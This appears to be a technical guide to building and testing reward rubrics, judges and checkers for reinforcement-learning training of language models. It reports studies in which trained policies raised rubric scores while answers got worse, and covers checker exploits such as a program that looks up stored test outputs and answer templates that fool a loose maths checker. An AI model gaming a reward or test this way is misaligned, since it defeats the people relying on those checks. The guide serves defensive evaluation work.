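An activation link can wrongly remove a penalty that depends on another criterion. In one example that Lv and colleagues gave their labelling model, the first criterion is that the answer mentions the patient's pregnancy, and the second penalizes recommending a drug that is unsafe in pregnancy. With a retention factor of 0, an answer that ignores the pregnancy and recommends the drug avoids the penalty. The scorer should use the prompt, not the answer, to determine whether the patient is pregnant.

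The graph can also be wrong. In a human audit of 180 links, 92% were valid, but the audit didn't cover links the model had missed. GEAR only reduces a dependent score, so it can't express alternatives, such as "gives the dose in milligrams or in tablets".

### What training on a medical sum did

Lv and colleagues scored their models with rubrics of the kind used in training. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (September 2026) measures both rubric coverage and appropriateness. Rubric coverage is the score on HealthBench's case-specific criteria, which resemble the training rubrics. Appropriateness is the score on separate physician criteria not used in training. These assess whether the answer gets the main decision right for the user, for instance whether it states an emergency referral clearly.

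Training Qwen3-4B on a weighted sum of medical criteria raised coverage from 26.6 to 32.1, but lowered appropriateness from 54.1 to 26.0 and made answers about four times as long. The trained model answered the five-word message "My baby has a fever" with 10,890 characters and failed both physician criteria, one of which requires that the referral not be buried in too much text.

In a repeat of the experiment with saved checkpoints, appropriateness on 300 prompts fell from 55.8 to 35.9 in the first 50 of 300 steps. Coverage rose steadily, so a developer who tracked only that measure would have missed the drop.

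The study's alternative, ProRubric, puts criteria into groups that pass only if every criterion in them holds. It does not change the training method. Before training, a language model sorts each prompt's 20 to 30 criteria into two to five groups. It rewrites each group as a short description ending with a failure clause, a sentence naming something that fails the group whatever else the answer contains. The judge reads each description and returns one yes/no verdict for the group.

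One training prompt comes from a user with neck and abdominal pain after a car accident. Its 32 criteria become four groups:

| Group | Weight | Examples of what fails it |
|---|---|---|
| Recognizing the emergency | 59 | presenting the situation as non-urgent |
| Possible causes | 118 | naming only harmless causes, or giving one definite diagnosis |
| Expected tests | 36 | leaving out CT scans of both regions |
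| Clear communication | 20 | using unexplained jargon |

Grouping changes what a policy gains by improving on one criterion. In a sum the rate is constant. In a group, if the criteria hold independently with probabilities $p_j$, the rate for criterion $i$ in group $k$ is

$$\frac{\partial\, \mathbb{E}[R]}{\partial p_i} = \frac{W_k}{\sum_\ell W_\ell} \prod_{j \in k,\; j \neq i} p_j$$

where $W_k$ is the group's weight. Suppose a group carries a quarter of the total weight and has three criteria. If the other two each hold 90% of the time, the rate is $0.25 \times 0.81 = 0.20$. If they each hold 20% of the time, it is $0.25 \times 0.04 = 0.01$. A policy therefore gains little by adding an easy remark to a group that it usually fails.

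### Was it the grouping?

ProRubric changes the wording as well as the combination, so the researchers trained several versions in between. These are averages over three training runs, except for the untrained model:

| Reward | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Sum | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Groups, original wording | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric without most failure clauses | 34.9 | 34.5 |
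| ProRubric | 35.0 | 36.8 |
| ProRubric with partial credit for groups | 35.1 | 36.3 |
| ProRubric with a single group | 33.5 | 36.9 |
| One overall rating, original criteria | 34.9 | 36.7 |

Grouping the original criteria without changing their wording recovered 8.9 of the 28.1 points lost under the sum. An overall rating recovered 10.7 points, as much as ProRubric did, which agrees with the earlier finding by Gunjal and colleagues. The researchers also tested the rewards before training by editing answers and rescoring them, and found that grouping removed most of the credit for simply naming a checklist item.

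In the table, giving a group partial credit on a four-level scale worked about as well as scoring it pass or fail, and the researchers don't claim that all-or-nothing groups are better. None of the better rewards scores each criterion alone and adds up the results. A single group did well on appropriateness but gave GRPO less to learn from, because every answer got the same reward in about two thirds of the sampled sets of answers.

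No version came near the untrained model's 54.1, partly because ProRubric still adds up its groups. In the car accident example, an answer that fails to recognize the emergency but passes the other three groups earns 174 of 233 points, or 0.75. Adding material also still raises the score, and the model's answers averaged 9,800 characters, compared with 3,000 before training and 11,700 after training on the sum.

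The results at 8 billion parameters were similar. Appropriateness fell from 62.5 to 29.5 after training on the sum, to 45.8 with ProRubric and to 47.6 with an overall rating.

### Length, judges, data and the KL penalty

Shortening the answers did little to improve the sum's appropriateness score, although length had seemed the most likely cause. Halving the response limit made answers 42% shorter, but the score only reached 27.1. Tripling the weight of critical criteria and removing credit for formatting and duplicates didn't help either, leaving the score at 25.3.

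**The judge** affects the size of the loss more than its direction. DeepSeek-V4-Pro produced the scores above. GPT-5.6-luna, from a different model family, ranked eleven models in nearly the same order, but it gave the untrained model only 33.7, the sum 14.4 and ProRubric 20.3. It scored the groups with original wording slightly higher than ProRubric, at 22.4. With a judge related to the one used in training, the measured loss under the sum was much smaller, 8.2 points instead of 28.1, which is a good reason to evaluate with an unrelated judge.

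On an existing set of physician labels, DeepSeek-V4-Pro agreed with physicians almost as well as physicians agreed with one another (0.62 compared with 0.65, on a scale from 0 to 1). Its agreement was lowest on complex responses, at 0.45 compared with 0.57 between physicians. This is a little worrying because the models under test write long answers.

Two judges, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GPT-5.6-luna, compared whole answers without a rubric. DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the untrained model to the sum-trained one in 66% of decided pairs, and GPT-5.6-luna did in 94%. They disagreed on whether the ProRubric-trained model was better than the untrained one. DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the untrained model in 33% of decided pairs, and GPT-5.6-luna preferred it in 80%. ProRubric is therefore fairly clearly better than the sum for medical advice, but it is unclear whether it is better than no training.

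Supervised fine-tuning on responses released with the same rubric dataset raised appropriateness to 66.3, with about the same HealthBench coverage as ProRubric, so the data were not the problem. Fine-tuning beat every rubric reward in the table on these two measures, but it hurt performance more on other benchmarks, including a 12-point drop on GPQA-Diamond for the larger model.

**The KL penalty** is a term that discourages the policy from moving away from the model it started as. A larger coefficient holds it closer:

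| KL coefficient | Sum: coverage | Sum: appropriateness | ProRubric: coverage | ProRubric: appropriateness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 32.1 | 26.0 | 35.0 | 36.8 |
| 0.005 | 28.8 | 25.8 | 30.2 | 36.9 |
| 0.01 | 27.7 | 27.9 | 30.5 | 48.0 |
| 0.04 | 28.4 | 49.3 | 28.4 | 53.6 |

With the sum, the penalty restores appropriateness only when it also stops most of the learning. ProRubric has a useful middle setting of 0.01, which keeps about four points of the coverage gain and loses six points of appropriateness.

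The combination rule may not be the only cause. In another experiment, the researchers added one criterion to every rubric, which checked whether the answer addressed the question, stayed in scope and suited the person asking. With the ordinary sum, this raised appropriateness from 26.0 to 34.2, nearly as much as grouping did, and raised ProRubric to 43.1 and the overall rating to 44.1. Some gain was likely because the new criterion is close to what the physician criteria check. The result still supports Mahmoud and colleagues' explanation that rubrics reward bad answers because they leave out important faults. A rubric author who suspects this problem should probably fix both the criteria and the way they combine.

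### Where the effect was weaker

For a comparison across subjects, the researchers scored answers on four general criteria, such as whether the answer addresses the main request first and avoids repetition. These are the changes from the untrained Qwen3-4B:

| Domain | After training on the sum | After training on ProRubric |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | −28.9 | −15.6 |
| Science | −11.2 | −3.7 |
| Dialogue | −7.1 | −0.3 |
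| Writing | +16.0 | +24.3 |

In writing, the sum improved the answers, and the researchers couldn't explain why. In dialogue, grouping the original criteria worked about as well as ProRubric. In science, neither grouping nor an overall rating recovered more than 3.2 points with the original wording, compared with 7.5 for ProRubric. Science criteria often require a whole derivation, which a policy can't satisfy by naming a term, so there was less unearned credit to remove. The science rubrics were also much shorter, averaging 7.5 criteria against 27 to 32 elsewhere, and four domains aren't enough to tell whether the subject or the shape of the rubric made the difference.

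The sum outscored ProRubric 62.9 to 61.1 on ResearchQA, a benchmark of scholarly questions. ResearchQA's rubrics reward covering many points, and ProRubric's answers sometimes left out minor ones. Rewards built from weighted criteria can also teach skills that carry over to other tests. In *Rubric-Grounded Reinforcement Learning*, Bhattarai, Boureima and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on criteria from technical documents and improved its results on four mathematics and science benchmarks unrelated to those documents. They did not test another combination rule, so a different one might have done better.

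### Why hard gates lost and groups won

Lv and colleagues found that hard gates did worse than a sum, while *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* found that strict groups did better than a sum. Both rules cancel credit when a requirement fails. The results may differ because the two rules need different numbers of verdicts to be right, though neither study tested this directly.

Judge errors compound when a reward requires every separate verdict to pass, as AdvancedIF's all-or-nothing reward does. With five requirements and a judge that is independently right 90% of the time on each, a perfect answer passes only $0.9^5 = 59\%$ of the time. If the judge gives one verdict on all five together and is right 90% of the time, it passes the perfect answer 90% of the time. GEAR's hard gates combine separate verdicts from a small judge, and one wrong rejection can cancel everything further down the graph.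 ProRubric's formula also multiplies criteria, but in practice the judge gives a single verdict for the group.

Separate verdicts do produce fewer false positives. An answer that fails exactly one of the five requirements passes only when the judge wrongly accepts that one and correctly accepts the other four, which happens $0.1 \times 0.9^4 = 6.6\%$ of the time, compared with 10% for a single verdict. Multiplying verdicts also produces many more false negatives, which may be acceptable for a safety check but leaves a policy with little to learn from.

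This explanation assumes that one verdict on five requirements is as accurate as one verdict on a single requirement, but a judge could easily overlook something in a long description. A simple test would be to keep ProRubric's groups but have the judge decide each criterion separately, then multiply the verdicts in code. If the benefit disappeared, judge errors would be the likely cause.

The studies' results may also differ because they used different models and judges, and because GEAR's links run in one direction. In a group, a failed detail would cancel the requirement it depends on, but in GEAR it doesn't. The difference in measures can't explain the whole disagreement, because ProRubric also beat the sum on coverage.

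For an author choosing a rule now, the evidence points to these uses:

| Form | When it suits | What to watch for |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | each criterion has value by itself, or broad coverage is the goal | easy criteria making up for a missed important one |
| Soft gate | some criteria depend on others, and the judge makes mistakes | missing links, and penalties that disappear along with their condition |
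| Hard gate | code can reliably check a minimum standard | one wrong rejection cancelling a good answer |
| All-must-hold group with one verdict | requirements are useful only together | other groups making up for a failed one, and too few passes to learn from |
| One overall rating | criteria overlap and nobody can defend exact weights | no record of why an answer scored badly |

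## Testing each scorer against answers with known grades

Most of the advice about sums, gates and groups depends on how often individual verdicts are wrong. An author can measure this before combining scorers by running each one alone on answers people have already graded.

The collection needs right, wrong and borderline answers. Suppose the task is to write a function that reverses a string. The right answers should include the reference solution and at least one program written another way, in case the scorer accepts only the form its author expected. The wrong answers should include a program that prints the reversed string instead of returning it, and one that stores the expected outputs of the ten tests and looks them up. The lookup program passes every test, so the tests scorer gives it 1.0. Answers A to E would not have revealed this false positive. A borderline answer might work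 on everything except an empty string.

Someone has to settle the grades of the borderline answers before running the scorer, because afterwards it is tempting to agree with whatever came out. For a scorer that returns a range of values, the author also has to fix in advance which scores count as acceptance. The results then come down to three figures:

- the false positive rate, which is the share of wrong answers that the scorer accepts
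- the false negative rate, which is the share of right answers that it rejects
- coverage, which is the share of all answers that get a verdict, as opposed to a crash, a timeout or a failure to read the answer

Some of the answers should come from the model that the scorer will grade. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of scorer errors, cites one scorer that rejected 68% of wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% from a strong one. A year-old collection of answers may therefore make a scorer look better than it is.

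### What a clean result is worth

Suppose a scorer accepts none of 60 wrong answers. If its false positive rate is $p$ and the answers are independent, the chance of this result is $(1-p)^{60}$. That chance falls to 5% when $p$ is 4.9%, so the test is reasonable evidence against rates above about 5%, but a scorer with a rate of 3% or 4% could still produce the same result. The upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of wrong answers, so lowering it to 1% takes about 300 wrong answers, with none accepted.

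When most answers are wrong, a scorer with a 5% error rate can still reward many wrong answers. If a policy gets 100 of 1,000 answers right, and the scorer rejects 5% of the right answers and accepts 5% of the wrong ones, it accepts 95 right answers and 45 wrong ones, so nearly a third of the rewarded answers are wrong.

The calculation also assumes that the 60 answers are independent trials. If they are six mistakes, each appearing ten times with different numbers, the scorer will probably treat all ten copies of a mistake alike, so the test is closer to six trials than to 60. With six trials, the upper limit is 39%.

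### Right answers in unexpected forms

Writing many right answers by hand is slow. Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, generated them by rewriting 4,990 reference answers to maths problems in ways that can't change the meaning, such as adding a full stop. Any rejection of such a rewrite is a false negative, and nobody has to grade anything. Xin ran four checkers, each scored only on the forms it claims to handle:

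| Checker | Accepted | Gave a verdict | Accepted, where it gave a verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text normalizer from DeepSeek-Math | 95.2% | 100% | 95.2% |
| Three-step checker ending in SymPy | 87.3% | 87.3% | 100% |
| math-verify, set to read LaTeX | 79.9% | 100% | 79.9% |
| math-verify, set to read plain expressions | 53.8% | 100% | 53.8% |

SymPy is a Python library for algebra, LaTeX is a markup language for formulas, and math-verify is an open-source answer checker from Hugging Face. All the test answers were correct, and in math-verify's LaTeX setting, 93% of the failures to accept them came from spaces and punctuation, which a few lines of code could remove before the comparison. The percentages depend on Xin's mix of rewrites, so they can't be used to predict how many of a real model's answers each checker would reject.

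The SymPy checker's failures were all parsing failures. For example, it returned no verdict on any fraction that wasn't in lowest terms. If the training code turns a missing verdict into a zero, a policy that answers 12/36 instead of 1/3 gets no reward, so in practice this is a false negative too.

Xin also tested the checkers on wrong answers that were off by one. The SymPy checker rejected all 1,081 of them where the correct answer was below 10,000, and accepted all 206 where it was 10,000 or more. Its second step allows a relative error of one part in 10,000, so it accepts 10,001 when the correct answer is 10,000. An author who had tested only the smaller numbers would have estimated the false positive rate at below 0.3%.

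### Fuzzing a checker

Fuzzing tests software by feeding it large numbers of generated inputs, many of them malformed. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (Ray, 2026) applies it to programs that compute rewards. The method starts from tasks with known answers and alters the answers in set ways, for example by contradicting the final result or putting the right number in the wrong place. It runs each altered answer through a loose and a strict version of the checker and saves both results. Each wrong answer that the loose version accepts and the strict one rejects reveals a specific flaw to fix.

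Ray wrote the loose checkers with deliberate but realistic bugs. The maths checker accepted an answer if the first number in it was correct. The tool-call checker checked only that an agent's structured request to a piece of software contained the required fields. The program checker ran only the visible tests and counted printed text as a correct result. Over ten runs, the loose checkers accepted an average of 83% of wrong maths answers, 87% of wrong tool calls and 56% of wrong programs, while the strict versions accepted none.

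Ray then added the strict checks one at a time:

| Task | Check added | Wrong answers still accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Maths | none | 100 of 120 |
| | require a marked final answer | 28 |
| | reject contradictory final answers | 28 |
| | tighten the numerical tolerance | 0 |
| Tool calls | none | 437 of 500 |
| | check the tool's name | 374 |
| | check the values of the arguments | 187 |
| | reject extra fields | 124 |
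| | reject duplicate fields | 62 |
| | reject any text around the request | 0 |
| Programs | none | 55 of 100 |
| | ignore printed text, check the returned value | 26 |
| | add hidden tests | 0 |

Two further checks on programs, for the function's name and for a time limit, had nothing left to remove. They can still be useful, since either might have removed a lot if it had come first, and the time limit also stops an endless loop from holding up the training run.

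The tool-call figures fall in steps of about 62 or three times that. Ray lists eight kinds of mutation for tool calls, and an eighth of 500 is 62.5, so each check seems to remove one or more whole kinds. The 87% therefore means roughly that the loose checker missed seven of the eight kinds. A different list would have given a different percentage, and the 87% doesn't estimate how often a real model would fool the checker.

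The strict checkers' zeros also need care, because Ray designed the checkers with the same kinds of mistake in mind. All the generated tool calls and programs were also wrong, so a checker that rejected everything would have done equally well. Ray did include four right answers in a separate test of 20 short programs. The loose checker accepted all 16 wrong programs, while the strict checker rejected them and accepted the four right ones. With only four right programs, though, the rate at which the strict checker rejects right answers could be as high as 53%.

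Ray's fuzzer can also keep the answers that only the loose checker accepts and mutate them again. After one such round, every generated case exposed a flaw, up from about half for maths and programs and 89% for tool calls. In another experiment, a simple search kept and varied the maths answer templates that earned the most reward. With the loose checker, it reached an average reward of 0.97, but the strict checker accepted only 15% of the answers. These searches chose from a fixed pool of templates, so they are a much easier test for a checker than wrong answers written by a strong language model.

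### The cost of strictness

Ray also ran generated answers through existing open-source checkers. On 60 wrong and 40 right maths answers, math-verify and a checker built on SymPy gave these results:

| Checker | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected | All answers accepted | All answers parsed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| math-verify | 10 of 60 | 0 of 40 | 50 of 100 | 90 of 100 |
| SymPy checker | 0 of 60 | 0 of 40 | 40 of 100 | 76 of 100 |

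In all ten answers that math-verify wrongly accepted, the correct value appeared somewhere in the text but was not marked as the final answer. Whether accepting such answers is an error depends on the task. Ray's rules require a marked answer, but a benchmark author who only wants to know whether the model found the value might accept some of them.

The SymPy checker removed these errors but parsed fewer answers. Both checkers accepted every right answer, and the only answers the SymPy checker stopped accepting were the ten wrong ones. All 24 answers it couldn't parse were therefore wrong. It accepted none of the 36 wrong answers it could parse, which puts the upper limit on its rate of accepting such answers at 8%. Strictness causes problems when right answers come in more varied forms, as in Xin's audit, where another SymPy-based checker gave no verdict on about one right answer in eight.

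Ray's third example is jsonschema, a library that checks whether structured data has the required form. It accepted none of 80 wrong tool calls, but it hadn't parsed any of them. A program that crashed on every input would have the same false positive rate of zero. Because the test included no correct calls, the problem couldn't show up as a high false negative rate. Only the coverage of zero shows that the library never judged anything. Both Ray and Xin write "N/A" when there are no cases to calculate a rate from, which is worth copying.

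Gupta and Joshi's survey offers a way to weigh the two kinds of error. Write $\rho^+$ for the false positive rate and $\rho^-$ for the false negative rate. A right answer earns $1-\rho^-$ on average and a wrong one earns $\rho^+$, so the difference between them is

$$J = 1 - \rho^+ - \rho^-$$

A strict checker that accepts no wrong answers but rejects 30% of right ones has a $J$ of 0.70. A looser one that accepts 10% of wrong answers and rejects 5% of right ones has a $J$ of 0.85, so it separates right from wrong better on average. If errors are random, the higher $J$ favors the looser checker, although Gupta and Joshi report evidence that false positives do more harm than false negatives at the same $J$. If a policy can learn what triggers the false positives, their rate will rise above 10%, and the strict checker is safer.

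An author can also combine a rule-based checker with a model. TinyV, one of the methods in the survey, consults a small language model only when a rule-based checker rejects an answer. This raised results by 2.6 to 2.8 points and added 6% to the time per training step. The TinyV paper doesn't report how many wrong answers the small model accepted, which an author would most want to know before copying the design.

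### Comparing a judge with experts

For PaperBench, Starace and colleagues built a separate test of the judge, called JudgeEval. They took five partial replications of machine-learning papers, graded every leaf of the rubrics by hand, and compared each judge's verdicts with the hand grades. OpenAI's o3-mini was right on 83% of leaves on average, compared with 48% for random guessing, and cost $66 per paper. The larger o1 was right on 84% but cost $830 per paper, and GPT-4o was right on 74% and cost $120.

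An error rate of 17% doesn't average out over hundreds of leaves. If the judge made both kinds of error at that rate, a submission that truly met 20% of its leaves would score $0.2 \times 0.83 + 0.8 \times 0.17 = 30\%$. Weak submissions gain because they have more unmet leaves for the judge to credit by mistake. The gap between two submissions would shrink by about a third, because $J$ is 0.66.

HealthBench's test is much larger. According to *MeditronFO* (2026), it has 29,511 judgements of whether an answer meets one of the benchmark's general criteria, with two to five physicians labelling each case. The measure is macro F1, the average of separate 0-to-1 scores for the "met" and "not met" verdicts. Comparing each physician with the others on the same case gives a baseline of 0.672. Gemma-4-31B, an open model, scored 0.698, so it agreed with physicians slightly more than they agreed with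 one another.

Gemma-4-31B's scores still aren't interchangeable with another judge's. Compared with OpenAI's published results, which came from a different judge, it graded OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b 6.9 points higher on the full benchmark, 11.6 points higher on the hard subset, and 6.4 points lower on the general criteria. A developer who switches judges therefore has to grade the old models again.

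It is useful to compare a judge's agreement with experts to the experts' agreement with each other. In *BLUEX v2* (2026), a benchmark of Brazilian university entrance questions, two reviewers agreed on 94.5% of 200 single-criterion verdicts. The judge agreed with one of them on 89.5% and with the other on 87.0%, and most of its errors were false acceptances.

*RubricEval* (Pan, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a larger study of single criteria, found less reassuring results. It collected 3,486 verdicts on whether an answer followed one particular instruction. It reports balanced accuracy, the average of a judge's accuracy on met and on unmet criteria, so guessing gives 50%. GPT-4o scored 84% on the easy cases. On the hard ones, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both scored 56%, while o3 scored 85%.

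Pan and colleagues selected the hard cases by keeping those on which four judge models disagreed. They then used two more models to settle the correct verdicts. One of the two was o3, which probably helps explain why o3 ranked first. When people checked 160 of the verdicts, they agreed with the official answer 85% of the time, so the test isn't much use for comparing judges near the top.

Their comparison of prompts is more useful to a rubric author. GPT-4.1 scored 82% when it judged one criterion per call and explained its reasoning first. When it judged the whole list in one call, it scored 70% with reasoning and 63% without. Putting ten criteria in one prompt to save money may therefore make the verdicts less accurate. The results also give some reason to doubt that one verdict on a group of requirements is as reliable as one verdict on a single requirement, although Pan and colleagues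 didn't test group verdicts. GPT-4o did especially badly on criteria about order (61%) and quantity (69%), which code can often check instead.

Expert grading is expensive, so Mahmoud and colleagues compared judges with the majority vote of three stronger models instead. On medical criteria, GPT-4o-mini wrongly accepted a criterion in 10.3% of verdicts and wrongly rejected one in 6.8%. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, the figures were 37.1% and 1.0%. These are percentages of all verdicts, so the share of unmet criteria that each judge wrongly accepted must be higher.

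The mistakes they found are a good basis for writing borderline answers. Judges gave credit when an answer met only part of a compound requirement, implied something it should have stated, or covered the right topic without making the required claim. For a criterion such as "tells the user to stop the drug and call a doctor", an author could write three answers that should fail: one that only says to stop the drug, one that only hints at calling a doctor, and one that discusses the drug's side effects in general.

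Another test needs no expert grades. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) used 1,000 HealthBench conversations and reversed the meaning of a criterion while leaving the answer unchanged. The judge reversed its verdict in only 17% of cases for one model's answers and 32% for another's. The wording of the reversal matters. An answer that never mentions doctors fails both "recommends seeing a doctor" and "advises against seeing a doctor", so an unchanged verdict would be correct. Adding "does not" to the criterion avoids this problem because exactly one version must then be true.

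OpenAI recommends a check for judges that return a number. Experts rank several answers to the same task, and the rubric's author confirms that the judge's scores put them in the same order, with no ties. One set of three answers is weak evidence, because a judge guessing at random would rank it correctly one time in six. The chance of it ranking five such sets correctly is 1 in 7,776. Correct order is mostly enough for GRPO, but a gate also depends on the scores themselves. A judge could correctly rank three answers with scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 and still let a bad one past a threshold of 0.5.

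### Asking the same judge again

A judge can give different verdicts on the same answer, so the author should repeat part of the test with nothing changed. Several studies from 2026 did this for single criteria. *SWE Atlas* covers questions about code, and *Automated Grading of Handwritten Assessments with Multimodal Large Language Models* covers exam papers. Gerek, Zahorulko and colleagues, in *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents*, judged 400 code changes, and Lee, Kim and colleagues, in *Into the Unknown*, judged 52 research papers written by AI agents.

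| Material | Runs | Criterion verdicts that were not unanimous |
|---|---|---|
| Questions about code | 5 | 0.8% |
| Handwritten exams | 4 | 2.9% |
| Code changes | 5 | 4.8% |
| Research papers, judged by Claude Opus 5.5 | 4 | 5.1% to 7.3% |
| Research papers, judged by GPT-6 Astra | 4 | 10.3% to 12.4% |

A judge model can give different verdicts on the same answers even at temperature zero, the setting that is supposed to remove randomness from its output. Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, ran four judges ten times each at this setting, asking which of two answers was better. Depending on the judge and benchmark, between 0.13% and 9.7% of verdicts flipped. With the main judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, the flips mostly averaged out and every rerun put the same models at the top. Ayyagari recommends reporting at least five reruns.

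Verdicts are less stable when the answers are similarly good. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had two small OpenAI models repeatedly judge pairs of such answers, and on average 13.6% of trials went against the majority verdict. Yagubyan shuffled the order of the answers between trials, and one judge favoured whichever came first, so some of that instability is bias rather than randomness.

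Consistent verdicts can still be wrong. Gerek and colleagues' judge was less consistent when it reasoned first, with 6.9% of verdicts not unanimous compared with 4.8% without reasoning, but reasoning made judges more accurate in Pan and colleagues' tests. It also matters which criteria the verdicts change on. In Lee and colleagues' study, Claude Opus 5.5 judged single criteria more consistently than GPT-6 Astra, but its four runs agreed on whether a paper passed the whole integrity check for only 69% of papers, compared with 87% for GPT-6 Astra. When a check is all-or-nothing, it makes sense to give the most repeat runs to the criteria that decide the result.

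Wrong or inconsistent verdicts sometimes come from the evidence a judge receives rather than from the judge itself. In tests for *RubricCraft* (2026), judges graded spreadsheets that GPT-6 Astra had produced. When the files lacked stored results for their formulas, judges using the study's own rubrics passed 43% to 62% of the wrong spreadsheets and changed their overall verdict on about 15% of all spreadsheets. Recalculating the files in Excel first lowered the false-pass rate by 16 to 18 percentage points and roughly halved the verdict changes. An author who sees many verdict changes should check what the judge receives before paying for more repeats.

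## Testing the combination: required orderings, fixed rules and the effect of small edits

A combined scorer can rank answers wrongly even when every part grades its own criterion correctly. Weights of 0.7 for tests and 0.3 for style wrongly put B above A, although both component scores were correct. Testing the scorers separately could not have found this fault, because it was in how they were combined.

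Testing a combination means checking whether the code computes the rule its author wrote down and whether that rule ranks answers as the author wants. An author can easily test the first thoroughly and never check the second. The 86 tests in Darktex's pull request cover only the code, and an automated reviewer cited them when it gave the pull request the top confidence score of 5 out of 5.

RhythmEnv, an environment that uses OpenEnv, has the same gap. Its agent manages five meters, including career progress and relationships, while trying to infer a hidden profile that affects its rewards, and each episode's grade combines six component scores. *Refactor grader to use openenv.core.rubrics.WeightedSum + Rubric subclasses* replaced a handwritten formula with OpenEnv's `WeightedSum` and reported identical behaviour because all 52 tests passed. Two of those tests were new, and they check that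 the grader is a `WeightedSum` with six parts of the right types, that the weights add up to 1, and that building the grader twice gives the same weights. Both would still have passed if the developers had swapped the weights for avoiding crashes (0.15) and for adaptation (0.25). A stronger test would run the old formula and the new grader on the same few hundred episodes and require equal scores.

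Even that comparison would not reveal a fault in the formula. The adaptation component gives credit for earning more per step in the second half of an episode than in the first. Suppose one agent earns the maximum of 3 on every step, while another earns 0 per step in the first half and 3 per step in the second. The first agent gets nothing for adaptation because it never improved, and the second gets full marks. Both get full marks for efficiency, because that component stops rising at an average of 1 per step. If the other four components are equal, the second agent scores 0.25 higher despite earning half as much in total. According to a comment in the code, the adaptation component guards against a "terrible-then-mediocre" strategy, but it doesn't guard against a strategy that goes from mediocre to excellent.

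The developers had already fixed one fault of this kind. The scorer had lacked a component for the accuracy of the agent's guess about the profile, so agents that only kept the meters healthy scored the same as agents that worked out the profile. According to the project's notes, reading the model's reasoning exposed the mismatch.

### A test suite for the coding scorer

Suppose the author of the coding scorer wants A first, then B, then C, with D and E both at zero. The tutorial's scorer, a compile gate followed by weights of 0.7 and 0.3, fails on two counts: B beats A, and D gets 0.30. The author therefore adds a test gate at 0.5 and raises the test weight to 0.9, since anything above 0.8 puts A ahead of B. With $C$ for compiles, $T$ for the share of tests passed and $Y$ for style, the new rule is

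$$S = \mathbf{1}[C = 1]\;\mathbf{1}[T \ge 0.5]\;(0.9\,T + 0.1\,Y)$$

The scorer gives A 0.96, B 0.91, C 0.55 and both D and E zero. The author should keep these five answers with the code as the start of a test suite that runs after every change.

**A truth table** tests the gates. The author types in component results directly, so these tests need no sandbox or judge. Style is 1.0 in every row:

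| Compiles | Tests | Required score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.4 | 0 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.4 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.5 | above 0 |

The last two rows have the closest possible values on either side of the threshold when there are ten tests. The second row, where the code doesn't compile but half its tests pass, could happen if the environment ran the tests on a build left over from the agent's previous attempt.

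**Ranked pairs** express the author's preferences. A must score higher than B, B higher than C, and C higher than D, and D and E must both score exactly zero. These tests should compare scores rather than require particular values for A, B and C, which would make them fail whenever someone makes a harmless adjustment to the weights.

A reference solution must score at least 0.95, and an empty file must score zero. Both should go through the whole environment, including the compiler and the real tests. If the reference solution scores zero, the cause is often a library missing from the sandbox, which the truth table can't reveal.

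An empty rubric needs its own test because some scorers give full marks when they have nothing to check. OpenEnv's empty sequence does this, and the documentation of Mastra, a framework for building agents, describes a rubric scorer that returns 1 if it finds no rubric when it runs. *Rubrics and deterministic checks*, a guide hosted by the Drupal project, describes software that takes a safer approach, giving no score to a question without executable checks and leaving it out of the average.

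**Meeting one more criterion must never lower the score.** In the coding example, compiling has two possible values, tests have eleven and style has two, which makes 44 combinations. There are 84 comparisons between combinations that differ by one step in one component, and a program can check them all in well under a second. A rubric with $K$ yes/no criteria has $2^K$ patterns of verdicts and $K \cdot 2^{K-1}$ comparisons. That is 5,120 comparisons for ten criteria and about 16 billion for thirty, so with thirty the rubric's author would have to test a random sample. For penalties, the test should check that committing one more fault never raises the score.

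This check would have flagged the dependency in Lv and colleagues' pregnancy example, where an answer that recommends an unsafe drug can lose points by mentioning that the patient is pregnant. It would also flag RhythmEnv's adaptation score if the author applied it to the single-step rewards.

**Scores must stay between 0 and 1**, which the program can check on the same 44 combinations. In Python, the condition should be `0 <= score <= 1`, because NaN fails it. A test that only rejects scores below 0 or above 1 would accept NaN.

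### Breaking the scorer on purpose

A suite that passes might be good, or it might be too weak to fail. Programmers test this by making small deliberate changes to the code and counting how many the suite catches, a technique called mutation testing. A scorer this small has few lines to change, so the author can do it by hand. Here are ten changes to the coding scorer:

| Change | Checks that fail |
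|---|---|
| Use weights of 0.7 and 0.3 | ranked pairs |
| Swap the weights, giving 0.1 and 0.9 | ranked pairs |
| Use weights of 1.3 and −0.3 | one more criterion, range |
| Remove the compile gate | truth table |
| Remove the test gate | truth table, ranked pairs, empty file |
| Leave the test gate at its default threshold of 1.0 | truth table, ranked pairs |
| Lower the test gate's threshold to 0.4 | truth table |
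| Use weights of 0.85 and 0.15 | none |
| Swap the two gates | none |
| Move the weighted sum in front of both gates | none |

The suite catches seven of the ten edits, and the other three need different responses. Swapping the gates can change the running time but never the score, so no test of scores could catch it. With weights of 0.85 and 0.15, A still beats B and the other tests pass, so the scorer is acceptable if the author has no further preferences. A test that A scores exactly 0.96 would catch this change, and is worth adding if the code is meant to match a published formula.

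The last change, putting the weighted sum first, is a real fault. The test gate then supplies the final score, which is just the share of tests passed. A gets 1.0, B gets 0.9, C gets 0.5, and D and E get zero. This is the order the author required, but style no longer affects the score. The suite can't detect this because none of its ranked pairs differs only in style. Requiring the tidy reference solution to score higher than A would catch the fault, because both pass every test and differ only in style.

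The table also shows what each check caught. Only the truth table caught the missing compile gate, through the row that looked impossible. The reference solution caught nothing, because a perfect, tidy program scores 1.0 under all ten changes, but it still guards against faults in the sandbox. The three changes that no check caught are more useful than the count of seven out of ten, which means little by itself because the author chose the changes and could have picked ten easy ones.

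### Editing answers and rescoring them

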